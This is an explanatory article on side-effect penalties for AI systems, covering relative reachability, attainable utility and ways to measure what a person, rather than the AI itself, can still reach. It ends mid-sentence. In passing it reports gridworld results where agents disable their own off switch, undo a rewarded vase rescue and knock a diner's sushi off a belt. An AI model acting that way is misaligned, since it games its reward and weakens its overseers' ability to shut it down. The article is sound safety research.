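# Measuring what another agent can still reach with its own actions, tools and knowledge

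## How reachability penalties work and whose actions they count

A reachability penalty is a deduction from an AI system's reward for making some situations in the world harder, or impossible, to bring about. Researchers proposed such penalties as a general guard against side effects, which are unnecessary damage a system does while pursuing its goal. The penalty gives a system a reason to avoid breaking vases or locking doors, even if its designers never mentioned either. Applying it requires measuring what remains possible, which depends on who is acting. Suppose a household robot puts a cup on a high shelf. The robot can take the cup down again, but a shorter person who lives in the house cannot reach it. Whether the robot has closed off a possibility, and should lose reward for it, depends on whose actions the penalty counts.

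### States, actions and the penalised reward

Most work on these penalties uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment; for the household, it would record where the robot, the person and the cup are. Each state has an action set, which contains the actions the agent can take there, including those its tools make possible. The transition function $p(z|x,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $z$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or a mix of actions, in each state. A reward function scores what the agent does, and in reinforcement learning the agent searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

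Designers cannot list in the reward function everything that they would like the agent to leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrated the problem with two tasks. In one, an agent has to get from one point to another, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Both agents will break something that they cannot mend, but the first could have walked around the vase, while nobody makes an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind therefore used a side-effect penalty, an amount subtracted from the task reward:

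$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies how much worse $s_{t+1}$ is than the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for a broken vase exceeds the small gain from the shorter path, but the penalty for broken eggs stays below the large reward for the omelette.

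### Reachability and relative reachability

The deviation measure needs a number for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state that lies three certain steps away has a reachability of $0.99^3$, about 0.97. If the best policy has an even chance of arriving in three steps and otherwise never arrives, the figure is about 0.49. A state that no policy can reach scores 0. With $\gamma_r=1$ time no longer matters, and $R$ is the highest probability of ever arriving.

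The obvious penalty is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. This unreachability measure jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the fault in a gridworld, a small world of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore the same for both, and the trained agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

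Their remedy, relative reachability, looks at all states instead of one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\big)$$

For each state $y$ of the $n$ states in the model, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from the present state, and counts only losses, so newly reachable states do not offset lost ones. It then averages over all $n$ states. Suppose the agent could reach all ten states of a model with certainty from the baseline and has now put two permanently out of reach. Without discounting, the penalty is 0.2 before weighting by $\beta$. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box right, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

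Discounting matters for damage that the agent could repair, as Krakovna explained in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If the agent breaks a vase and mending it takes time, states with an intact vase take longer to reach than if the agent had gone around it, so the agent still receives some penalty.

The choice of baseline changes what the agent learns to do. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every loss since it began, including losses it did not cause, so it has an incentive to prevent them. The inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes the penalty for losses that would have happened anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt and rewarded the agent for lifting it off before it fell. The vase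 would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had skipped only its last action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized only once for each action and has no reason to undo the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the calculation projects both states forward without further action and compares them along the way. This baseline still requires a sensible definition of doing nothing. If an agent driving on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

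### Attainable utility

Reaching exact states is a narrow idea of what an agent can do. Attainable utility is the expected return that an agent could obtain if it pursued a given goal from the present state. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli built a penalty on it in 2019, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, and subtracts a penalty for how much the agent changes its own ability to achieve other goals, as Turner described it on AXRP (2021). In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions and $V_r(s)$ for the best return under reward function $r$ from state $s$, the measure is

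$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Reachability is a special case of the best return, with one reward function per state that gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, assuming that the agent cannot enter the state twice in the same run. The remaining difference is that this formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Either penalty can use either rule, and the choice can change the agent's behavior. In a gridworld where the agent could disable its own off switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents under the inaction baseline disabled it when the penalty counted only losses, but not when the penalty also counted gains.

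### Whose policies the maximum covers

Both measures contain a maximum over policies, and every one of those policies consists of the AI's actions. One can see this by writing reachability step by step, as Krakovna and colleagues did to compute it. For $x\neq y$,

$$R(x;y)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\gamma_r\,R(z;y)\big]$$

where the next state $z$ has probability $p(z|x,a)$, and $R(y;y)=1$. Only $a$, the AI's action, is open to choice. Whatever a person does between one step and the next is already inside the transition function $p$. To make this explicit, write $h$ for the person's action, $q(h|x)$ for the probability that the person takes it in state $x$, and $P(z|x,a,h)$ for the chance that the two actions together lead to $z$. Then

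$$p(z|x,a)=\sum_h q(h|x)\,P(z|x,a,h)$$

The calculation takes the best of the AI's actions and the average of the person's, so it reflects what the person is likely to do and leaves out what they could do but probably will not. Two neighbours with the same habits produce the same transition function, even if only one of them could climb on a chair to get the cup if she wanted it.

The quantity $R$ is therefore the AI's reachability. Measuring the person's reachability would require policies made up of the person's actions, and an explicit assumption about what the AI does meanwhile. The two can differ in the case of the cup. The robot can fetch it down in a few steps, so the robot's own reachability hardly falls and its penalty is almost zero, however much reachability the person has lost.

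Later refinements still measured the AI's own abilities. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and others replaced the penalty with an extra reward for the AI remaining able to perform future tasks. They suggested learning from human feedback which future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion for relative reachability, with a learned weight for each state. Such weights would bring human preferences into the calculation, and a robot could learn from them that people care a great deal about cups. But it would then take more care to preserve its own ability to fetch the cup.

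### The diner in the sushi gridworld

An experiment in the 2018 paper shows where a person fits in the model. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it avoids the dish or steps onto the dish's square and knocks the sushi off the belt.

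Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of penalty and baseline over 10,000 episodes, tried eight values of $\beta$ for each and kept the best. They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the food away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the dish alone. With the starting state as baseline, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi is whole, and the penalty counts all of those states as losses relative to the start. The agent can keep those states reachable by knocking the dish off the belt, and even a small penalty is enough to make it do so because both routes earn the same reward.

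Agents penalized under the cruder unreachability measure did not interfere, but only by accident. No action could restore the starting arrangement, so the penalty was 1 whatever the agent did. Krakovna attributed the result to an artifact of the gridworld on the AXRP podcast.

The diner in this model has no action set and no goals. The agent's calculation includes the diner only as a property of the belt, where food that reaches the end disappears. The penalty counts what the agent might have done with the sushi, so a person's meal counts as a loss of options. With either of the inaction baselines, the agents scored close to 1 because the sushi also disappears in the comparison state. This prevents the interference, which is a considerable improvement for a robot that shares a house with people, but it does so by treating the meal as something that would have happened anyway, and the calculation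 still leaves out the diner's own options.

### Recognition of the gap

*Reframing Impact*, Turner's 2019 series of posts on the forum LessWrong (TurnTrout, 2019), informally discusses the abilities of other agents. One post is titled "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact". Turner's view was that impact happens to agents. On this view, jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but matter to no one, and a broken vase matters because its owner can no longer get something she wanted.

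Even so, Turner had a reason to keep the AI's own abilities in the penalty. He was worried about very capable systems that seek power. An AI that is penalized for any increase in its own abilities has less to gain from taking control away from people, even if it knows nothing about them or their wishes. The off-switch experiment fits this reasoning. Turner gave 65% credence to the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalizing gains in its ability to achieve other goals. Both penalties measure what the AI can do. With the cup on the shelf, the person loses something and the robot gains nothing, so a check on the robot's power will not detect the loss.

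The shelf example comes from Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues' *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). A tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf does not hinder its own later use of the object, but it may hinder shorter agents. The researchers worked in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a described start to a described goal. They gave each agent its own set of actions and counted the goals that the other agents could no longer reach because of the robot's plan.

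Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Be Considerate*. They pointed out that a deviation measure can, in general, take other agents into account, but that every specific measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed is based on the agent's own ability to reach states. Their method still treats other people as part of the environment, following fixed policies, but the agent's reward includes the returns those people can expect once the agent has finished.

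Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, made the same criticism of both families of penalty, which they said work "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". They proposed scoring a state by the discounted probability that a person attains a given goal from it, and called this a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. To compute this score, the AI needs a model of how the person would act for each goal they might have. Relative reachability does not require such a model.

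## Defining what a person can reach with their own actions and tools

To count what a person can reach, a planner needs a specification of which actions belong to the person and when the person can use them. Klassen and colleagues specified both for symbolic planning, where nothing changes unless an agent acts and every action has one certain result. This rules out chance and delay, so a person can reach a goal if and only if some sequence of their own actions leads to it.

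### Actions that belong to one agent

In this setting, a function $\delta(s,a)$ gives the state that follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It is undefined when the action is impossible, such as unlocking a door without the key. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. A goal is a set of states, and reaching any one of them achieves it. For example, the goal "the cup is on the table" contains every state in which the cup is on the table, whatever else is true.

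Klassen and colleagues call such a world a shared environment if its action set is a union of separate sets, $A=A_1\cup\dots\cup A_n$, with one set for each agent. Agent 1 is the AI whose plan is in question. The other agents can be people, animals or machines. A goal $G$ is achievable by agent $i$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta(s,\hat\pi)\in G\quad\text{for some }\hat\pi\in A_i^*$$

where $A_i^*$ contains every finite sequence of agent $i$'s actions. The robot's ability to lift a cup down from a shelf therefore has no bearing on whether the person can get it. The same restriction excludes help from other people. Two neighbours who could carry a sofa together cannot carry it under this definition, unless the modeller adds the pair as an agent with both sets of actions.

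The AI carries out its whole plan first, and then one agent, possibly the AI again, tries to achieve a goal. Klassen and colleagues compared this to roommates sharing a kitchen, where each cooks alone, knowing that someone will want to cook afterwards, and should leave the kitchen usable.

### Lost goals and spoiled plans

Suppose agent $i$ could achieve $G$ at the start. The AI's plan has a goal side effect on $i$ if $i$ can no longer achieve $G$ once the AI has finished. To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of a goal and an agent, each achievable at the start, and gives each pair a weight. The score of a plan $\pi$ that begins in state $s_0$ is

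$$\sum_{(G,i)} w(G,i)\; I\big[\,G\text{ is unachievable by }i\text{ in }\delta(s_0,\pi)\,\big]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With all weights at 1, the score is the number of lost goals. Klassen and colleagues call a plan goal-preserving if no other plan for the AI's task has a lower score.

If the weights are the probabilities that a given agent will pursue a given goal next, the score is the chance that the next agent can't reach its goal. A designer can also use the weights to express how important it is to keep an option open, even one that nobody expects to use. A fire exit would then get a large weight, although it would get almost none if the weights were probabilities.

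The AI can also block an agent's particular way of reaching its goal while leaving other ways open. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect. It occurs when agent $i$ could initially have achieved $G$ by following a policy $\rho$, but following $\rho$ no longer achieves $G$. The score for policy side effects is again a weighted sum, this time over pairs of a goal and a policy. These side effects are worth avoiding because they force people to work out a new plan.

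Every goal side effect comes with policy side effects. If no sequence of $i$'s actions leads to $G$ any more, then no policy of $i$'s can lead there either, because a policy only produces such sequences. The reverse does not hold, since a closed street can block a commuter's usual route to work when she may still get there by another.

Klassen and colleagues illustrated both scores with a small grid of Canadian wildlife. A robot truck has to drive to a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals and the score is 3. The truck can also clean as many as three cells. On a route where it does so, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still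 reach the fountain, so only the wood is out of reach and the score is 1.

The animals had a plan for each goal before the truck set out, and two of these plans still fail after the cleaning. The beaver's plan for the wood fails because the wood is out of reach. The raccoon's plan fails because oil still lies on its intended path, although it can reach the fountain by another path. When the researchers had the planner minimize spoiled plans instead, it found a route that spoiled only one. Every route puts at least one goal out of reach, and each unreachable goal spoils a plan, so this route must also have put exactly one goal out of reach, the same number as the cleaning route.

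### How the planner simulates the other agents

To find a goal-preserving plan, Klassen and colleagues turned the AI's planning problem into a longer one that includes the other agents' attempts. They used STRIPS, a standard planning language in which a state is a list of true facts. Each STRIPS action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and lists of the facts that it makes true or false. The longer problem adds a fact that records whose turn it is, and each action requires that it be its owner's turn. A complete plan then runs as follows, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, set out in their proof:

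1. The truck acts until it reaches the factory.
2. A special "clone" action saves a copy of every fact about the world as the truck left it, and ends the truck's turn.
3. The planner picks a pair from the list, say the beaver and the tree. A "reset" action restores the saved copy and starts the beaver's turn.
4. The planner looks for actions of the beaver that lead to the tree.
5. If the beaver is at the tree, the planner can tick the pair off at no cost. Otherwise it has to cross the pair off, at a cost equal to the pair's weight.
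6. The planner returns to step 3 for the next pair, until every pair has a tick or a cross.

The planner then searches for the complete plan with the lowest total cost. It can cross off a goal that the beaver can reach, but doing so adds unnecessary cost, so the lowest-cost plan crosses off only lost goals. Its cost is therefore the lowest possible score, and the truck's part of the plan is goal-preserving.

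The planner chooses the beaver's moves as freely as it chooses the truck's. Step 4 searches for the best the beaver could do. Reachability penalties normally take this kind of maximum over the AI's actions alone.

Only a cross is penalized. The truck's own driving is not, so the truck would take a detour of any length to save a single goal. The side-effect penalties of Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, have a weight $\beta$ that sets how much of its task reward an AI should give up to avoid side effects.

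The planner can check for policy side effects without simulation because the other agent's plan is already on the list. It works backwards through that plan to find which facts must hold for the last action to succeed, then for the last two, and so on. If the world as the truck left it meets any of these conditions, the other agent can complete its plan from that point.

### Results on twelve problems

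Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the wildlife grid and on eleven problems adapted from the International Planning Competition. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers; in storage, hoists move crates into depots; and in floortile, robots paint patterns on a floor but cannot stand on painted tiles. The researchers made each aircraft, hoist and painting robot a separate agent with its own actions. They compared ordinary plans and goal-preserving plans with plans that change as few facts as possible beyond those in the AI's goal. They set all weights to 1.

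| Problem | Goals on the list | Lost: standard plan | Lost: least change | Lost: goal-preserving | Seconds to find the goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 38.0 |
| floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 56.4 |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97.2 |
| storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| storage-c2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21.0 |
| storage-c3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 53.7 |
| six others | 2 to 4 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 to 54.6 |

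The goal-preserving plans lost one goal in total, compared with ten for the standard plans and four for the plans that minimize change. These totals make the evidence look broader than it is, because storage-c2 and storage-c3 are copies of storage-c with irrelevant objects added, and the standard plan lost nothing on seven of the twelve problems. Klassen and colleagues cautioned that such counts depend heavily on the details of each domain.

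Floortile-a is the most informative row because a plan meant to be cautious did harm there. The plan that minimized change altered two facts outside the robot's task, compared with six for the standard plan, but it left another agent unable to reach a goal that was still reachable under the standard plan. Counting changed facts gives every fact the same weight, including those that determine whether another robot can get past. The same weakness appears in a milder form in the wildlife grid, where minimizing change reduced the number of altered facts from 17 to 13 but saved none of the three goals.

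Goal-preserving plans took between 14 and 97 seconds to find, while standard plans took about half a second. Most of this difference is expected, because the planner has to solve another problem for every goal on the list. Some of it may come from the software, because the clone and reset actions required a different planner from the one used for standard plans. The researchers' program also took from 0.9 seconds for storage-c to 48.5 seconds for storage-c3 to build the longer problem, although the additional objects, like many in a real house, had nothing to do with the task.

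### What the planning version leaves out

The definition assumes that the agents act in turn. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made the same assumption in their work on reinforcement learning and thought it was a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are away. It is a much worse approximation for a robot that shares the kitchen with the residents.

The score counts only the next goal, as Klassen and colleagues noted in their slides for the paper. If a robot uses all but two of the eggs, whoever cooks next can still make an omelette, so the score is 0 even if three people wanted one. The planner restores the saved state before each attempt, so the score doesn't reflect that two people may need the same eggs.

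The score also does not account for delay. If a goal took three steps before the AI acted and takes three hundred afterwards, it still counts as achievable and the AI receives no penalty. Klassen and colleagues mentioned that a loss of quality could also count as a side effect, but they did not test this.

Finally, someone has to give the planner a description of each agent's actions, facts detailed enough to distinguish a broken vase from a whole one, and a list of goals. Omitting a goal can do active harm. Klassen and colleagues warned that a robot might disrupt its surroundings further to protect the listed goals, and make unlisted ones unreachable.

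### Substituting the person's policies into relative reachability

Relative reachability already allows for chance and delay, so it is natural to put the person into it. The formulas below do not come from either research group. They are a substitution into the definitions of Krakovna and colleagues, with the person's policies in place of the AI's:

$$R_H(x;y)=\max_{\pi_H}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_H^{\,N(x;y)}\right]$$

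The maximum runs over policies $\pi_H$ that consist of the person's actions. $N(x;y)$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ if the person follows $\pi_H$, and $\gamma_H$ is a discount factor for the person. The number of steps also depends on the AI, so the formula is incomplete until one says what the AI does meanwhile. Let $\sigma(a|x)$ be the assumed probability that the AI takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let $A_H(x)$ be the set of actions open to the person there. As before, $P(z|x,a,h)$ is the chance that the AI's action $a$ and the person's action $h$ together lead to $z$. Then $R_H(y;y)=1$, and for $x\neq y$

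$$R_H(x;y)=\gamma_H\max_{h\in A_H(x)}\ \sum_a\sigma(a|x)\sum_z P(z|x,a,h)\,R_H(z;y)$$

This formula reverses the two agents' roles by taking the best of the person's actions and the average of the AI's. The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is an AI that does nothing once its task is done, as in the planning version. An AI that keeps acting alongside the person needs a different $\sigma$ and can change the result completely. The maximum also assumes that the person knows the full state and chooses perfectly.

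Using $R_H$ directly in relative reachability causes a problem that the AI's version does not have. Every state includes the robot's position. In a model where the robot is in the kitchen or the hall and the cup is in one of three places, there are six states. The person can move the cup anywhere but cannot move the robot. If the robot goes from the kitchen to the hall and stays there, the person can no longer bring about the three states with the robot in the kitchen. The average loss over the six states is 0.5, although the person can still do everything with the cup that they could before. The robot's own reachability barely changes, because it can walk back.

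Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) met a related difficulty with a similar measure in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They trained a helper agent to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within $n$ steps. Because the state includes both agents' positions, the helper could have made the leader's future appear more varied by moving unpredictably itself. The researchers therefore calculated the variety that remains once the helper's actions are given. Their count also differs from $R_H$ because it includes any state that the leader has some chance of reaching under its present policy, so a state with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as a certain one.

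For the person's reachability, a simple remedy is to replace single states with goals in the planning sense. Let $R_H(x;G)$ be the reachability of any state in the set $G$, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the collection of goals. The loss for the person is then

$$d_H(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\max\big(0,\;R_H(s'_t;G)-R_H(s_t;G)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the present state and $s'_t$ the baseline. With the cup's three possible places as the goals, the robot's walk to the hall costs nothing. The designer now has to choose $\mathcal{G}$. Heitzig and Potham, who also define goals as sets of states, make the weak demand that every state belong to at least one goal. That leaves a great deal of freedom, and a collection with ten goals about cups and one about medicine will give a robot odd priorities unless the designer adds weights.

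The planning score of Klassen and colleagues is a special case of this formula. If every action is deterministic, the AI does nothing after its plan, the baseline is the starting state and $\gamma_H=1$, then $R_H(x;G)$ is 1 for an achievable goal and 0 for any other. The loss $d_H$ is then the fraction of the goals in $\mathcal{G}$ that the person could achieve at the start but cannot achieve now. This equals their score for a single person with a weight of $1/|\mathcal{G}|$ on each goal.

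Using the starting state as the baseline is harmless in classical planning because only the AI changes the world during its plan. Elsewhere it causes problems, even when the measure is of what the person can reach. Suppose the collection in the conveyor belt example has two goals, that the diner has eaten the sushi and that the sushi is whole, and the diner can take a dish only from the end of the belt. Compared with the start, eating the sushi makes the second goal unreachable, and knocking the dish off the belt makes the first unreachable. Both have a loss of 0.5, so the robot has no reason to let the diner eat. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each of the robot's actions with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the meal causes no loss, while knocking the dish away still causes a loss of 0.5.

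### Tools

The action set $A_H(x)$ depends on the state, as it also can in Heitzig and Potham's model. This is how the calculation accounts for tools. A person can turn a screw only in states where they hold a screwdriver. In STRIPS, holding the screwdriver is a precondition of turning the screw.

Klassen and colleagues gave the example of a robot that still has a screwdriver when its plan ends. Nothing is broken, and a person who needs the screwdriver is as physically capable as before, but they can no longer pick it up. No sequence of their actions leads to a state where they can turn a screw, so they cannot reach any goal that requires a turned screw. A measure based on the robot's actions would not show this loss, because the robot still has the tool.

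Losing an action does not always make a goal unreachable. A person who loses a screwdriver but has another in the drawer can still achieve the same goals, with a slight delay. The formula therefore adds up losses over goals, not over actions or tools. A robot could replace a ladder with a sturdy stepladder without a penalty, provided the person can climb it and it reaches as high.

This makes the penalty sensitive to errors in the list of actions. If the modeller forgets that the person can stand on a chair, the calculation overstates the harm of a high shelf, and the robot becomes overcautious. If the modeller includes a climb that the person cannot manage, the calculation misses a real loss. The second error is worse for the person because it does not show up in the penalty.

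### Strength and reach

The model can represent bodily limits in two ways. If a limit clearly determines whether an action is possible, the model can treat it as a precondition. For example, a person can take an object from a shelf only if the shelf is no higher than they can reach. If success is uncertain, the model keeps the action in the set and accounts for the limit in the transition probabilities.

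With uncertain actions, the consequences of failure matter as much as the chance of success. Suppose a person who tries to lift a heavy pot off a high shelf succeeds one time in five. If a failed attempt leaves everything as it was, they can keep trying. Undiscounted, their reachability for the goal of having the pot down is 1, and with $\gamma_H=0.99$ per attempt it is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.2}{1-0.99\times0.8}\approx0.95$$

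If a failed attempt breaks the pot, the figure is $0.99\times0.2$, about 0.2. A model that includes only the chance of success would be the same for both shelves. It would also leave out the effect of tiredness on a person whose chance falls with every attempt. To include that effect, the modeller has to make tiredness part of the state. A probability for each action doesn't fully capture differences in skill, because skill also affects which actions a person thinks of trying.

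### The person's own time scale

In the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, the world advances by one step whenever the AI acts, so the discount applies once per AI action. Suppose a robot takes ten actions in the time a person takes one, and the person needs three actions to reach a goal. A discount factor of 0.99 per robot action gives the person a reachability of $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74, while the same factor per human action gives $0.99^3$, or 0.97. Discounting per robot action would therefore make the person appear less able if the robot got a faster processor, even though the person had not changed.

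Heitzig and Potham give each person a discount factor separate from the one the robot uses for planning. They require it to be below 1 because a goal can lose its relevance while the person is still working towards it. To be useful, the factor should refer to ordinary time. Suppose a robot locks a room and loses the key, and a locksmith can come in two days. Without discounting, reachability for the goals in that room stays at about 1. If a goal loses half its value with each week of waiting, reachability falls to 0.82. If it loses half each day, as it might when the room contains someone's medicine, reachability falls to 0.25. A single discount factor for all of a person's goals will be wrong for some of them, so a careful designer would set one for each goal.

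### Physical ability and permission

People forgo many actions because they are not allowed to take them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent's options depend on both a tool and access rules. An agent that has used a key to collect a package from a mail room must leave the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the common area. Of the five other agents that may want to collect packages later, two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. The researchers rewarded the first agent for the chance that a later agent could start its errand. This is closer to reachability than the measure they used in most of the paper, the expected return of other agents.

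The acting agent lost one point for every step it took. With a weight of 1 on the others, it left the key in Room 1, the nearest place, where 40% of them could use it. With a weight of 5 it walked to Room 2, where 80% could use it, and with a weight of 25 it went all the way to the common area. The key is intact and available in each case, but the set of people allowed to reach it changes, and a description of the key and the building without the access rules would miss that.

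In that model, a forbidden room is one that an agent cannot enter. For a person, the designer has to decide whether $A_H(x)$ contains everything the person is physically able to do or only what the person is allowed to do. The wider set hides losses because if a robot locks an office that an employee could open with a crowbar, the office still counts as reachable, and the robot is penalized at most for the delay. The narrower set counts the lock as a loss, but it leaves out actions that anyone would take in an emergency, such as breaking a window to escape a fire.

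The model can handle both cases correctly if it treats permission as a part of the state that can change and as a precondition of the action. Breaking the window is then an available action only when the building is on fire. The penalty can also apply when a robot cancels someone's access card, even though no object has moved and the person is as strong as before. It would also apply when a parent asks the robot to lock up the bleach, because the child loses the ability to open the bottle. The designer can prevent this by removing that goal from the child's list or giving it a weight of zero.

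## How the AI's reachability and the person's come apart

The example of the cup on the shelf is small enough to work through by hand with both definitions. The cup can be on the table, on a low shelf or on a high shelf. The robot can move it between any two of these places in one action. The person can move it between the table and the low shelf in one action, but can't put it on the high shelf or take it down from there. The model leaves out where the robot and the person are standing, so it has only three states. The robot does nothing while the person acts, and the person does nothing while the robot acts. The cup starts on the table and would have stayed there without the robot, so the table is the baseline.

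### The cup and the two shelves

The robot puts the cup on the high shelf. It could bring about all three states before the move and still can, so its relative reachability penalty without discounting is 0. Before the move, the person could have had the cup on the table or on the low shelf. Now the person can reach only the state that the cup is already in, so their average loss over the three states is 2/3.

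Now let both have a discount factor of 0.9 per action. The robot's reachability for the table falls from 1 to 0.9, because it would need one action to put the cup back. Its reachability for the low shelf stays at 0.9, and the gain for the high shelf does not count. The average loss is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The person's reachability falls from 1 to 0 for the table and from 0.9 to 0 for the low shelf, so the average loss is

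$$\frac{(1-0)+(0.9-0)+0}{3}\approx0.63$$

The same calculation for a move to the low shelf gives a useful comparison.

| The robot moves the cup from the table to | Robot's loss, undiscounted | Person's loss, undiscounted | Robot's loss, discount 0.9 | Person's loss, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the low shelf | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| the high shelf | 0 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The robot's loss is small, but more importantly, it is the same for both shelves. Suppose the robot's task is to clear the table, and it gets 0.1 more reward for using the high shelf because that shelf is nearer. If the penalty depends on the robot's own reachability, both shelves carry the same penalty, so the robot will choose the high shelf whatever the weight $\beta$. If the penalty depends on the person's discounted reachability, the person loses 0.6 more when the robot uses the high shelf, so the low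 shelf is the better choice for any $\beta$ above 1/6.

Other penalties on the robot's abilities don't distinguish between the shelves either. If the formula counts gains as well as losses, the robot's figure is 0.07 for either shelf. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* showed that, in worlds without chance, the extra reward for future tasks produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Before weighting, that reward is 0.90 for either shelf and 0.93 for leaving the cup alone. The robot's ability to fetch the cup helps the person only if the robot later does so when the person wants it.

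The person's measure can also penalize the robot for helping. Suppose the cup starts on the high shelf and the robot brings it down to the table. The person gains two states but can't put the cup back up, so the undiscounted loss is 1/3. If gains counted as well, the figure would be 1, the highest possible. A penalty on the person's reachability should therefore count only losses, and only for goals that someone might have. With two goals, having the cup on the table and having it on the low shelf, the penalty is 0 for bringing the cup down and 1 for putting it up.

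### Changes that help one and harm the other

The robot's reachability can also move in the opposite direction from the person's. Suppose the robot holds the only key to a cupboard, and the goal is to have the cupboard open. If the robot gives the key to the owner, who does not intend to open the cupboard, the robot's reachability for this goal falls from 1 to 0 and the owner's rises from 0 to 1. A penalty on the robot's own losses of reachability gives it a reason to keep the key, and the penalty is the same whether it gives the key to the owner or drops it down a drain.

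Counting the owner's losses instead removes the robot's reason to keep the key, but doesn't give it a reason to hand the key over. If the robot had done nothing, the owner could not have opened the cupboard, so compared with that outcome, the owner loses nothing whether the robot keeps the key or hands it over. Only a reward for the owner's gains would favour handing it over.

In the opposite case, a robot still holds a screwdriver when its plan ends. Klassen and colleagues remarked that this side effect may be good for the robot and bad for everyone else who needs the tool, and that whether it counts as negative depends on whom it affects. Suppose the screwdriver was in a drawer, and either the robot or the person could turn a screw in two actions, by taking the tool and then using it. With a discount factor of 0.9, both had a reachability of 0.81. Once the robot holds the tool, it needs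 only one action, so its reachability rises to 0.9, while the person's falls to 0. A penalty that counts only the robot's losses is 0. A penalty that also counts the robot's gains is 0.09, a ninth of the person's loss.

### The imitation argument

An AI that can do everything the person can do may still have this problem. It can reach any outcome the person can reach, but an action that reduces the person's options doesn't necessarily reduce its own.

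Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Suppose that for every state $x$ and every action $h$ of the person, the AI has some action $a$ that gives the same chance of each next state:

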